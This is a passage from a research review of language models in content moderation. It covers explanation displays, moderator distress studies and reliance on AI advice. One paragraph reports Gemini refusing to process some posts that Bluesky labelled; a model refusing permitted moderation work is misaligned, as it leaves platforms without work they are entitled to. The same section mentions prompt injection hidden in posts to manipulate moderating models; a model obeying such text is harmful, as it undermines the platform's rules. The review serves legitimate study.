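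To test whether a rule influenced a verdict, one can remove the rule from the prompt and see if the verdict changes. Majumdar and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing prompts that included more or less of the policy. Gemma gave the same flag-or-allow verdict at every level of detail on 95% of the random posts, and Qwen did so on 96%. This stability is not surprising, since most of those posts were plainly harmless, but most of the models' labels also stayed the same on posts that Bluesky had labelled. A model can therefore quote a detailed rule in support of a verdict it would have reached without that rule.

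A moderator deciding on a single post needs to know whether the rule applies, and can check that without knowing what happened inside the model. Knowing what happened inside the model matters more to someone who wants to find out why it keeps making the same mistake, or to a platform that tells a user why it removed her post.

### Help with reporting illegal posts

Part of the review queue comes from user reports. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content, and each report must include a sufficiently substantiated explanation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language-model assistant helps users write such reports. Their 450 participants, recruited through Prolific, were ordinary internet users in Germany, not moderators.

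Each participant saw a feed of 12 invented posts, two of them illegal under German law. They had to report these, choose the provision that each one broke and explain their choice. One post, for example, called refugees an infestation, which falls under incitement to hatred. The researchers divided participants into three equal groups:

- One group worked without help.
- One saw a single suggested provision with a short reason.
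- One saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

For both assisted groups, the researchers made the advice right on one illegal post and wrong on the other.

| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

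When the advice was wrong, participants who saw arguments for and against did 28 points better than those who saw a single suggestion. Plausible errors, such as suggesting incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred, misled the most people, and suggestions from an unrelated area of law misled fewer. If these figures held at every level of accuracy, the single suggestion would lead to better decisions only with an assistant that was right more than about 86% of the time.

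Two coders rated the participants' own explanations from 1 to 5 for coverage of the legal elements, proportionality, depth of reasoning and overall quality. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these. People who worked alone scored slightly lower on all four measures than those who saw a single suggestion, but the differences were at most 0.15 points and could easily be chance. The ratings therefore don't support the abstract's warning that a single suggestion can make people's explanations worse than they would be without help.

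The format of the help changed decisions but left the text mostly unchanged. Sekwenz and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two assisted groups only with each other, so it is unclear whether either kind of help is better than none. As in the earlier experiments with two-sided explanations, it is also unclear whether participants weighed the arguments or skipped them. The group with a single suggestion saw one answer highlighted, so part of the difference could come from leaving every option unselected for the other group.

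### The case against relying on a prompt

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to policy-as-prompt moderation on technical and political grounds. They present no new data. On the technical side, they argue that a prompt influences a model without binding it. The model's developer has usually given it other instructions, which take priority over the platform's. Posts can also contain text designed to manipulate the model (prompt injection). A platform that adds a rule to its prompt therefore can't be sure that the model will apply it.

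The Bluesky results partly support this. Llama Guard 4 improved when given Bluesky's policy but still did worse than the general model it came from. Gemini refused to process up to 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, evidently because of its developer's own restrictions. For most posts, however, the general models applied the policy reasonably well. The disagreements among moderators show that written guidelines don't guarantee how people will behave either. The objection is strongest against platforms that skip testing because changing a sentence is easy, and Neumann and colleagues recommend measuring how each change affects the model's decisions.

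Their political argument is that a community may lose control of its rules. Policies written for moderators leave room for discussion and local knowledge, but a prompt has to suit the model, so a community may end up changing its rules to fit what the model can apply. Volunteers who no longer apply the rules themselves also lose practice in interpreting them.

Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so for the Bluesky study, researchers used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft detailed rules from the documentation of Hive, whose software Bluesky uses. A model that quoted one of these rules word for word would be quoting Claude's summary, not a rule Bluesky had adopted. On a real platform, quoting a rule word for word is useful only if the moderator and the model work from the same text.

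Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for its actions. A good explanation can help a user contest a decision, but it doesn't meet this objection, because a person still has to answer for the decision.

### Hard cases for people and models

Explanations would be most useful if models did well on the posts that people find hard. Davidson's experiment suggests that people and models often have trouble with the same decisions. He showed 1,854 people pairs of synthetic posts that imitated online hate speech and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the same pairs.

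Davidson varied the difficulty by changing the slurs. The choice is easy when one post contains a racist slur and the other a mild insult, but when both contain the same slur, the reader has to weigh other details, such as the topic or the replies. People took 31% longer over pairs with the same slur, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more reasoning. People also took about 69% longer when neither post had a slur than when one had a racist slur and the other had none.

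Longer reasoning is a sign of effort, but it doesn't show that models make more mistakes or give worse reasons on hard pairs. The experiment couldn't test that because the task had no right answers. *BIASX* provides more direct evidence, though from an older model. It found that GPT-3.5's explanations were correct more often for the easy posts than for the difficult toxic ones. The Bluesky study is consistent with this. Its human annotators disagreed most about rude, intolerant and threatening content, and models often disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe. Explanations are probably still least reliable where moderators need them most, but nobody has measured this for current models.

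Davidson proposes using the length of a model's reasoning to pick out difficult cases for human review. When averaged over pairs with the same combination of slurs, reasoning length and the time people took had correlations between 0.85 and 0.93. For individual decisions the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19, so reasoning length accounts for about 2% to 4% of the variation in how long people took. A platform could use reasoning length to find the kinds of post that are difficult to judge, but it would be a weak guide to whether a moderator should distrust the explanation of a particular post.

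## Workload and distress among moderators

A display that doesn't make moderators more accurate could still be worth having if it made their work less tiring or less upsetting. In *BIASX*, full explanations made the task feel less demanding than the name of the targeted group alone did, though a less demanding task can still be upsetting. Two other experiments measured how people felt before and after judging hateful posts. One tested explanations of anti-Asian tweets, and the other softened the wording of hateful comments. Neither included free-text explanations, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of such explanations.

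### Distress in the job itself

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators, recruited mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material. On standard questionnaires, 48.5% scored high enough for probable depression and 25.9% for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

Such questionnaires can flag more people than a clinical interview would. In a second sample of 19 moderators near Seattle, five scored above the PTSD threshold, but interviewers diagnosed only one with current PTSD. They also found a current mood disorder in three of the 19 moderators, and in none of 26 data labellers and technical support workers with similar incomes and working hours. These numbers are small, and the comparison can't show that moderation caused these disorders.

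The hours a day moderators spent on distressing material did not reliably predict their symptoms. Most spent about four hours or less, so the hours varied little and an effect would have been hard to detect. In the larger sample, moderators who were more distressed by intrusive memories of the material had more severe symptoms. Gauthier and colleagues suggest changing how the software presents content, but they did not test any displays. Most of the moderators also reviewed pornography, terrorism and child abuse, so a better display for hateful text could relieve only part of their distress.

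### Two kinds of explanation for anti-Asian hate speech

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, tested whether explanations affect moderators from the targeted group differently. Their 283 participants were crowdworkers in the United States, about half of them Asian. Each judged 12 tweets that a RoBERTa-based classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate related to COVID-19. Six of the flags were wrong, according to the dataset's labels.

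One group of participants saw only the tweet and the classifier's verdict. A second group also saw highlights. A third saw a counterfactual explanation, which is a version of the tweet with just enough changed to flip the verdict. In one tweet, "chinese virus" became "corona virus". The researchers wrote these versions by hand because software-generated versions distorted the tweets.

The researchers measured discomfort by asking participants to rate six negative emotions, such as sadness and anger, from 1 to 5 before and after the task. The total rose by 3.4 points without an explanation and by 1.7 with highlights, a significant difference. With counterfactuals, it rose by about 2.9 points, a figure calculated from the separate results for Asian and non-Asian participants.

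Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, the relief would come with a greater risk of misjudging subtle posts, where the insult depends on the whole sentence. But participants took longer with either kind of explanation than without one, so it isn't clear that they read less.

The researchers measured workload by the time participants took and by their answers to six questions about effort, frustration, time pressure and similar demands. They report no significant overall effect on perceived workload, despite the extra time participants took.

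The accuracy results are of little use. Participants averaged 47.6% with highlights and 46.5% with counterfactuals, below the 50% they would have scored by answering "hateful" every time. The paper reports a significant difference of 0.34 standard deviations between the two displays, but the printed averages and standard deviations imply only about 0.1.

### Unequal effects on Asian and non-Asian participants

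With counterfactuals, discomfort rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants and by 1.7 among the others. Asian participants also felt significantly more discomfort with counterfactuals than with highlights. But with counterfactuals they were faster than the others, taking an average of 257 seconds over the 12 tweets compared with 349. Nguyen and colleagues think Asian participants may have been quicker because they had more experience of anti-Asian hate.

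If moderators from the targeted group work faster, platforms could have a financial incentive to send them the posts that upset them most. The researchers suggest that regulators could fine platforms for doing this, or that platforms could send such posts to moderators of other races. Sending the posts to other moderators would spare the targeted group, but those moderators might recognise implied insults less readily.

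The evidence for these differences is weak. Five measures and three displays allow 15 comparisons between displays and another 15 between the two groups of participants. If there were no real differences, one or two of the 30 would be expected to reach significance by chance. The paper mentions no correction for multiple tests, and the lowest p-value it gives for any of these comparisons is .012. Also, if the gap between the groups is significant with one display but not with another, that doesn't prove that the first display widened the gap.

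### What "fair" means here

Nguyen and colleagues study whether explanations are fair to the people who read them, whereas earlier researchers studied whether explanations make decisions fairer to the people those decisions affect. They call an explanation fair if it does not harm particular groups of readers, and they test this by comparing Asian with non-Asian participants.

They also test individual fairness, the idea that similar people should have similar experiences. Participants answered nine questions about matters such as their background and whether they had been victims of hate speech. The researchers used the answers to calculate a distance between each pair of people, from 0 for identical answers to 1 for opposite ones. For the most similar pairs, they then calculated

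unfairness = (1 − distance) × difference in outcome

Suppose two people have a distance of 0.1, and the task raises one person's discomfort by 2 points and the other's by 7. The unfairness for this pair is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

On this measure, highlights were the fairest display for discomfort, followed by counterfactuals and then no explanation. However, both kinds of explanation were less fair than no explanation for time, perceived workload and agreement with stereotypes. The ranking for discomfort may simply reflect how much scores varied between people. Discomfort scores varied least with highlights and most without an explanation, and more variation usually produces larger differences between similar people.

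Both definitions compare readers with one another, so a display that upset everyone equally would count as fair. A platform that cares about its moderators would also have to check how much discomfort the display causes overall.

### Softening the comments

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes the hateful post itself, which highlights and counterfactuals leave in full view. The system covers the name of the targeted group and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones that the researchers had generated with GPT-4o. In a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall", the moderator would see a grey box in place of "women" and "embarrassing moment" in place of "downfall", and could click either one to reveal the original.

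The 80 participants, with an average age of 24, judged 100 Korean news comments for a fictional platform. Half of the comments were hateful. Only 11 participants had ever moderated an online community. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20:

- The control group saw the original comments, with targets highlighted and offensive expressions underlined.
- The second group saw comments with the targets hidden.
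- The third saw comments with softened expressions.
- The fourth saw both changes and could reveal the originals.

The next table shows how severe participants rated the hateful comments, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how they felt before and after the task. Emotional balance runs from −24 (entirely negative) to +24 (entirely positive), and higher fatigue scores mean more fatigue.

| Display | Severity | Emotional balance before | After | Fatigue before | After |
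|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 3.94 | 12.00 | 1.95 | 2.60 | 9.05 |
| Targets hidden | 3.56 | 10.65 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 6.20 |
| Expressions softened | 3.66 | 10.35 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 8.35 |
| Both, originals on request | 3.58 | 10.35 | −0.30 | 3.75 | 10.50 |

All three altered displays made the comments seem significantly less severe. But participants in every group felt much worse after the task, and neither emotion nor fatigue differed significantly between the groups. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between any two groups, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. However, the group with the full system ended with the worst average scores for both emotion and fatigue.

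The altered comments did not significantly affect accuracy:

| Display | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments kept | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 79% | 62% | 96% | 18.1 |
| Targets hidden | 75% | 54% | 96% | 18.1 |
| Expressions softened | 80% | 67% | 93% | 26.1 |
| Both, originals on request | 79% | 71% | 87% | 25.2 |

Park and colleagues emphasise the higher recall in the two groups that saw softened expressions, but the differences in recall were not statistically significant (p = .173). The higher recall also seems to have come with more deletions of harmless comments. Compared with the control group, participants with the full system deleted 9 percentage points more of the hateful comments and about 9 percentage points more of the harmless ones. The paper doesn't give the share of harmless comments kept, but it can be calculated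 from the accuracy and recall, since half of the comments were hateful.

The researchers attribute the higher recall to slower, more careful thinking, the same theory that *BIASX* draws on. Participants may instead have become more willing to delete comments. One who saw softened expressions said she often imagined the worst possible original wording and deleted the comment on that basis.

### Feeling protected without feeling better

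Participants nevertheless valued the system. 75% agreed that softened expressions had helped protect their mental well-being, and 45% said the same of hidden targets. About a third found the option to reveal the originals protective and at least half did not, although most found it useful for making decisions.

In interviews, some participants said that the system gave them time to prepare for offensive expressions. Others said that it kept them from absorbing the commenters' opinions. A participant in the control group described beginning to wonder, after reading attacks on some baseball players, whether the players really had done something wrong.

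Park and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between these opinions and the measurements. First, participants who saw softened expressions took about 40% longer, so they spent more time with each hateful comment. The extra time can't explain the result for hiding targets, which added no time but also did not significantly improve emotion or fatigue.

The researchers' second explanation is that guessing the hidden or softened words took mental effort, which may have cancelled out the relief. This fits all three altered displays, but they did not measure the effort separately.

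The third is that the 18-minute session was too short for a benefit to appear. Commercial moderators work far longer at a time. However, the session was long enough to lower the control group's emotional balance by 10 points, so the system had plenty of distress to reduce. A longer test could still reveal effects that build up, such as a gradual change in moderators' own opinions.

The severity ratings may also have measured something other than distress. People who read a milder comment will rate it as milder, even if judging it leaves them feeling just as bad. Similarly, most of the professional moderators at Snapchat preferred tagged spans to policy labels, but that preference doesn't show whether the tags made their work less upsetting.

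### The cost of spelling out an insult

Free-text explanations make implied insults explicit. The comment "It's too heavy for you" only implies an insult, but an explanation in the *BIASX* format names women as the target and adds the stereotype "too weak to carry heavy things". A moderator who might have missed the insult in the comment then reads it in the explanation.

Free-text explanations could very often add demeaning content to a moderator's day. Suppose a moderator reviews 600 posts a day and the tool adds a stereotype to half of them. She would read 300 stated stereotypes on top of the posts. If the tool were wrong about one in five, 60 would be stereotypes that the posts never expressed, and some of those might be about a group she belongs to.

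The closest evidence comes from the study by Nguyen and colleagues, whose counterfactuals also made people read a second version of a hateful post. Participants rated their agreement with three anti-Asian statements before and after the task, and the researchers averaged the increases, counting any decrease as zero. The average was 0.19 points on a five-point scale with counterfactuals and 0.10 without an explanation. Because it leaves out the size of any decreases, it doesn't show whether agreement rose overall. The researchers suspect that some edited tweets were still hateful, and that labelling them "non-hate" made the remaining hostility seem acceptable. But two of the three statements criticised the Chinese Communist Party, so agreeing with them may reflect an opinion about a government more than prejudice against Asian people. Free-text explanations might also have a different effect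 from counterfactuals, because they present the stereotype as the reason a post is objectionable.

Explanations could even reduce strain. If Park and colleagues are right that guessing at hidden meanings is tiring, an explanation that states the meaning would save moderators that effort, even if it was upsetting to read.

No published study appears to have measured how free-text explanations affect moderators' distress over weeks of real work. Google's two-week trial of highlighted keywords reported accuracy and review time. Gauthier and colleagues followed moderators for three months but did not compare displays. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that few long-term studies have examined moderators' exposure to sensitive content of any kind.

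Such a test is feasible because researchers at Google have already measured emotion in a live review queue for images. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, found that showing the images in greyscale significantly changed their emotional impact, while complete blurring made reviewing difficult.

A test of explanations would also need to include experienced moderators. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had more than 300 moderators judge 200 invented text posts and showed them pictures of baby animals or landscapes during breaks. The pictures had little effect, and the longer people had worked as moderators, the more negative their experience was. Crowdworkers who judge a dozen tweets may therefore react quite differently from moderators who have read such posts for years.

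## When an explanation helps and how to display it

The experiments described so far seem to contradict one another. Tags sped up moderators at Snapchat but slowed down crowdworkers, and explanations helped when experts wrote them but not when GPT-3.5 did. The studies differ in who took part, what the participants judged and how often the advice was right. In the table, each arrow points from the result without the display to the result with it.

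| Study and participants | Material | Display | Advice right | Accuracy | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues, 480 crowdworkers | Wikipedia comments | prediction and highlights | 37.5% | 54.4% → 52.4%, not significant | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 454 crowdworkers | 20 difficult and 10 easy posts | GPT-3.5 explanation | 83.3% | 61.8% → 61.8% | 10.6 → about 15 |
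| Same study | same posts | expert explanation | 100% | 61.8% → 66.5% | 10.6 → about 15 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2,400 crowdworkers | 100 tweets | GPT-3 explanation | set by the researchers | ratings moved up to half a point (of five) towards the explanation | |
| Calabrese and colleagues, 25 professionals | mostly explicit posts | policy label | 90% | no significant change | no change from 18.1 |
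| Same study | similar posts | tagged spans | 90% | no significant change | 18.1 → 16.8 |
| Carvallo and colleagues, 100 crowdworkers | explicit and implicit hate | intent tags | not reported | 67% → 79% | 27.0 → 33.3 |
| Thomas and colleagues, Google moderators | live user reports | highlighted keywords | not reported | recall +9 points, precision +11 | no significant change |
| Jain and colleagues, crowdworkers | 280 uncertain factual sentences | quoted evidence | 60.5% | 67.3% → 73.3% | longer |
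| Same study | same sentences | evidence, reasoning and verdict | 60.5% | 67.3% → 69.8%, not significant | longer |

Participants in the first two studies chose one of four answers, while those in most of the other studies made a yes-or-no decision. A five-point change in accuracy in one row may therefore not be equivalent to the same change in another.

### Why the results differ

People who already do well have little to gain from explanations. Explanations made no difference on the easy posts in *BIASX*, while the crowdworkers who gained from intent tags had much more room to improve. But low accuracy doesn't guarantee that a display will help. Participants in the Wikipedia experiment started at 54% accuracy and gained nothing, probably because the highlights marked words they could see for themselves. An intent tag or an expert explanation gives readers information they may have missed.

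Experience alone doesn't explain the results either, since Google's professionals apparently improved while Snapchat's did not. This may be because Google's moderators chose from more than 20 policies, while Snapchat's judged only hate speech.

The quality of the explanations mattered even when their format stayed the same. In *BIASX*, only the experts' explanations, which were always right, raised overall accuracy.

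Research in other fields has produced similarly mixed results. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, the 2024 meta-analysis *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. The combination is more likely to help when people are better at the task than the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task. According to Guo, Ustun and Hullman's *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), roughly half of the studies in the meta-analysis gave people explanations, and the explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

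The moderation results only partly fit this pattern. Intent tags and quoted evidence both raised accuracy, and both do part of the task while leaving the verdict to the person. But participants in the Wikipedia experiment were better than the model and still gained nothing from its predictions. To benefit, they would have had to know which predictions were right.

### What an explanation can add

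Guo and colleagues analyse explanations with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. They imagine an ideal reader who knows how every kind of post relates to the rules and draws every correct inference from what is on the screen. They prove that an explanation cannot improve this reader's decisions. The software computes the explanation from the post and its own prediction, both of which the reader already has, so the explanation adds no information.

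Explanations can help because moderators fall short of this ideal. A moderator may be tired, or may not know that a phrase alludes to hanging. An explanation can make up for these gaps, but it can't help much with posts that moderators already understand.

The proof does not cover material the moderator cannot see. If the software had access to the video of the woman moving house and the moderator saw only "It's too heavy for you", information from the video could help even an ideal reader. This supports displaying context from outside the post.

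Guo and colleagues define three quantities for judging an explanation:

- The theoretical value is the difference between the ideal reader's score and the best score possible without looking at individual cases.
- The human-complementary value is the part of that difference that people's unaided decisions do not already capture.
- The behavioural value is the change in people's scores when they see the explanation.

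A researcher can estimate the theoretical value before recruiting anyone. In the Snapchat experiment, answering "violation" every time would have scored 90%, so even a perfect reader could have added only 10 points of accuracy. In *BIASX*, half of the posts were toxic, so a perfect reader could have added 50 points on the two-way measure.

The calculation also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a missed violation counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful removal as 9. Removing every post in the Snapchat experiment would then do an average of 0.9 units of harm per post, compared with 0.1 if both errors counted as 1. With that much harm to prevent, an explanation that helped moderators recognise the few harmless posts could be well worth having.

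Guo and colleagues applied their method to the decision whether to order a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. They compared four kinds of explanation by how much an ideal reader could infer from each alone. Similar past cases were more informative than scores showing which features had influenced the model, but all four kinds contained far less useful information than the patient's full data. If the same is true of posts, a moderator who reads the explanation and skips the post misses most of the useful information.

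### Weighing right advice against wrong advice

For a display tested on real people, the formula from the ten-post example becomes

net gain = *q* × (gain when the advice is right) − (1 − *q*) × (loss when it is wrong)

Here *q* is the share of advice that is correct (*r* in the earlier formula), and the baseline is people working without the display.

In the fact-checking data, for example, the assistant was right on 60.5% of the uncertain sentences. When it was right, its evidence, reasoning and verdict raised participants' accuracy from 71.3% to 86%, a gain of 14.7 points. That adds 0.605 × 14.7 = 8.9 points to their accuracy across all the uncertain sentences. A loss of 22.5 points on the other 39.5% would cancel this gain, because 0.395 × 22.5 is also 8.9.

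The actual loss was probably about 16.5 points, which leaves a net gain of 2.4. These numbers are approximate because the published averages for right and wrong advice don't combine exactly to give the overall ones. With the same gain and loss, the display would do net harm if the assistant were right less than about 53% of the time.

*BIASX* gives a less favourable example. Expert explanations produced a gain of 7.2 points on difficult toxic posts, while GPT-3.5's wrong explanation of one such post produced a loss of 15.6 points. If these effects were typical, a tool would have to be right about 68% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. GPT-3.5 was right on 60% of the difficult toxic posts. However, the researchers chose the post with the 15.6-point loss as an illustration, and the average loss was probably smaller.

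A positive net gain shows only that people do better with the display than without it. The software alone may still be more accurate than people using the display. The formula also gives every error equal weight, so a platform that is more concerned about wrongful removals should calculate the gain separately for harmless posts.

### What explanations cost in time

Zhang and colleagues reported a median of 10.6 seconds per post without explanations. At that speed, an eight-hour shift of 28,800 seconds would cover about 2,717 posts. At 14.9 seconds, roughly the median with a full explanation, it would cover about 1,933. If a fifth of the posts came with an explanation, the average would be

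0.8 × 10.6 + 0.2 × 14.9 = 11.46 seconds

and the shift would cover about 2,513 posts.

Moderators take breaks during an eight-hour day, and professionals may work at a different speed from crowdworkers. An estimate cited earlier puts a platform moderator's workload at 600 to 800 items a day. If every item had an explanation that took an extra 4.3 seconds, this would add 43 to 57 minutes a day, or 9 to 11 minutes if only a fifth had explanations.

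Explaining every post takes about 41% more working time. A platform could instead use that time to have a second moderator judge two posts in five. This is a serious alternative because majority verdicts were more accurate than individual ones in the fact-checking experiments. None of the experiments in the table compared explanations with second opinions.

### Explaining every post or only the difficult ones

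Expert explanations in *BIASX* raised accuracy by about 7.5 points on difficult posts but did not help with easy ones. In a queue where a fifth of the posts are difficult, they would produce about 1.5 more correct decisions per 100 posts. Showing an explanation with every post would add 430 seconds per 100 posts, or nearly five minutes for each additional correct decision. Showing explanations only with difficult posts would reduce that to about a minute for each additional correct decision. This assumes that explanations cause the same delay on easy and difficult posts, but Zhang and colleagues do not report whether they do.

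The researchers suggest limiting explanations to difficult posts, but they did not test this. The main obstacle is finding these posts. The researchers found theirs by comparing a classifier's verdicts with known answers, which a live tool doesn't have. A live tool could treat low confidence as a sign of difficulty, but it would then show no explanation for posts that its model gets wrong with high confidence.

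The advice would also be less reliable, because GPT-3.5's explanations were right for 83% of all the posts in *BIASX* but only 75% of the difficult ones. However, moderators would no longer see a long run of correct explanations on easy posts that might lead them to trust the tool too much.

### Showing evidence or a verdict

Jain and colleagues found in their experiments that quoted evidence without a verdict did not cause the over-reliance that complete fact-checks did. They cite a 2023 fact-checking study by Si, Goyal and colleagues in which retrieved sources had the same advantage.

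Evidence is therefore the safer choice for uncertain posts, though people need time to read it and may gain little from it once they have more practice.

A tag or an explanation can imply a verdict even without the word "violation." For a post that may be harmless, a more neutral display would show the surrounding conversation and the full rule with its exemptions.

### Giving advice before or after a first judgement

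Having moderators enter a verdict before they see the advice can also limit over-reliance. Jain and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) as evidence that this can help. They also cite research that explains over-reliance as a trade-off, in which people accept advice because checking it takes effort. A moderator who has already judged the post has done much of that checking.

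Wrong output from the system can still mislead people who make their own judgement first. In the news experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, all participants rated each article before seeing the system's rating, and wrong system ratings still made their final answers less accurate. No group saw the system's rating from the start, so we can't tell from this experiment whether judging first reduced the harm. People may also become attached to their first answer and reject good advice, in which case they would rely on the system too little instead of too much.

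The moderator's first verdict also shows what they would have decided alone, so the platform can measure over-reliance directly, using posts whose correct verdicts it knows.

A tool could show an explanation only when its verdict differs from the moderator's. The added time would then depend on how often moderators read the advice. If both are right on 80% of posts and their errors are unrelated, they would disagree on 32%, and the average time would rise from 10.6 to about 12 seconds. They would both be wrong on 4% of posts, so no explanation would appear on those. That share is probably higher for subtle toxicity, because people and models tend to miss the same implied insults. None of the experiments in the table tested this arrangement.

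### Routing by confidence or displaying the score

In the fact-checking study, confidence scores were more useful for routing sentences than as part of a display.

The average doesn't show how many mistakes routing leaves unreviewed. The assistant made about 236 mistakes on the 1,918 sentences, and about 125 of them were on sentences where it was confident enough to decide alone, so no reviewer would have seen them. A platform that routes by confidence therefore needs people to check a random sample of the confident decisions.

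Confidence is an even weaker guide when a model is applied to material unlike its training data. Lai and colleagues trained a toxicity model on Wikipedia comments and applied it to Reddit. Even when it flagged only comments it scored as at least 93% likely to be toxic, 42% of its flags were wrong. The researchers had once let a version of the model report comments in a Reddit community, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because of false alarms.

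Their alternative, conditional delegation, has people decide in advance where to trust the model. In their 2022 experiment, 240 crowdworkers searched comments for keywords and wrote at least ten rules each. A typical rule would be "if a comment contains this word and the model calls it toxic, report it". For comparison, some participants wrote ordinary keyword rules, which report every comment containing the word. Half the participants worked with Wikipedia comments and half with Reddit comments.

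| Comments | Delegation rules compared with the model alone | Delegation rules compared with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (familiar to the model) | higher precision | higher precision |
| Reddit (unfamiliar) | higher precision | no better |

The rules worked partly because they combined a word that a person chose with the model's assessment of the sentence. "You" would be useless as an ordinary keyword, but it was a good rule on Wikipedia because the model could usually distinguish comments that attacked someone from those that just addressed them.

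Lai and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped people write rules. Some participants saw highlights, and others also saw a list of the words the model most often relied on. Neither improved the rules' precision. The list helped participants write rules faster, but on Reddit their combined rules were less precise than those of people who saw only the model's predictions.

The researchers suspect that the list led participants to choose a common swear word that on Wikipedia is a good sign of an attack but on Reddit is often harmless. But that word can't explain the difference, since 59% of participants chose it with the list and 59% chose it with predictions alone. Other listed words are more likely causes, such as "idiot", which was among the ten most popular choices only for participants who saw the list.

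Lai and colleagues point out that real moderators know their platform's language better than crowdworkers do and can test rules on past decisions. Delegation could therefore work better in practice than in the experiment. It would still do little to catch subtle toxicity, because the rules apply only to comments that the model already flags. For example, a rule that matches the word "you" would not remove "It's too heavy for you" if the model classifies the comment as harmless.

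### Short or complete text

Shortening a display does not always speed up review. In the Wikipedia experiment by Carton and colleagues, highlighting only the most toxic passage saved no time compared with full highlights. In *BIASX*, participants took as long with just the name of the targeted group as with a full explanation.

Longer text can also work better, as step-by-step explanations did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. But assuming each side took up half of the two-sided display, a step-by-step explanation was about 50 words longer than a short one and took about 12 seconds more to read. That is longer than the typical *BIASX* participant spent on a whole post without help. Moderators may also stop reading before the end, as some participants did with the long two-sided text.

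One compromise is to show a short reason and let the moderator open the rest. The fact-checking assistant had expandable sections like this, but the researchers did not compare them with a fully expanded display. The visible part should make the verdict easy to check. For the comment about the box, it could highlight "for you", state that the remark assumes women are weak, and name the rule on stereotypes.

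A line such as "two of five runs found no violation" would show the moderator uncertainty that a short reason leaves out, and take about two seconds to read.
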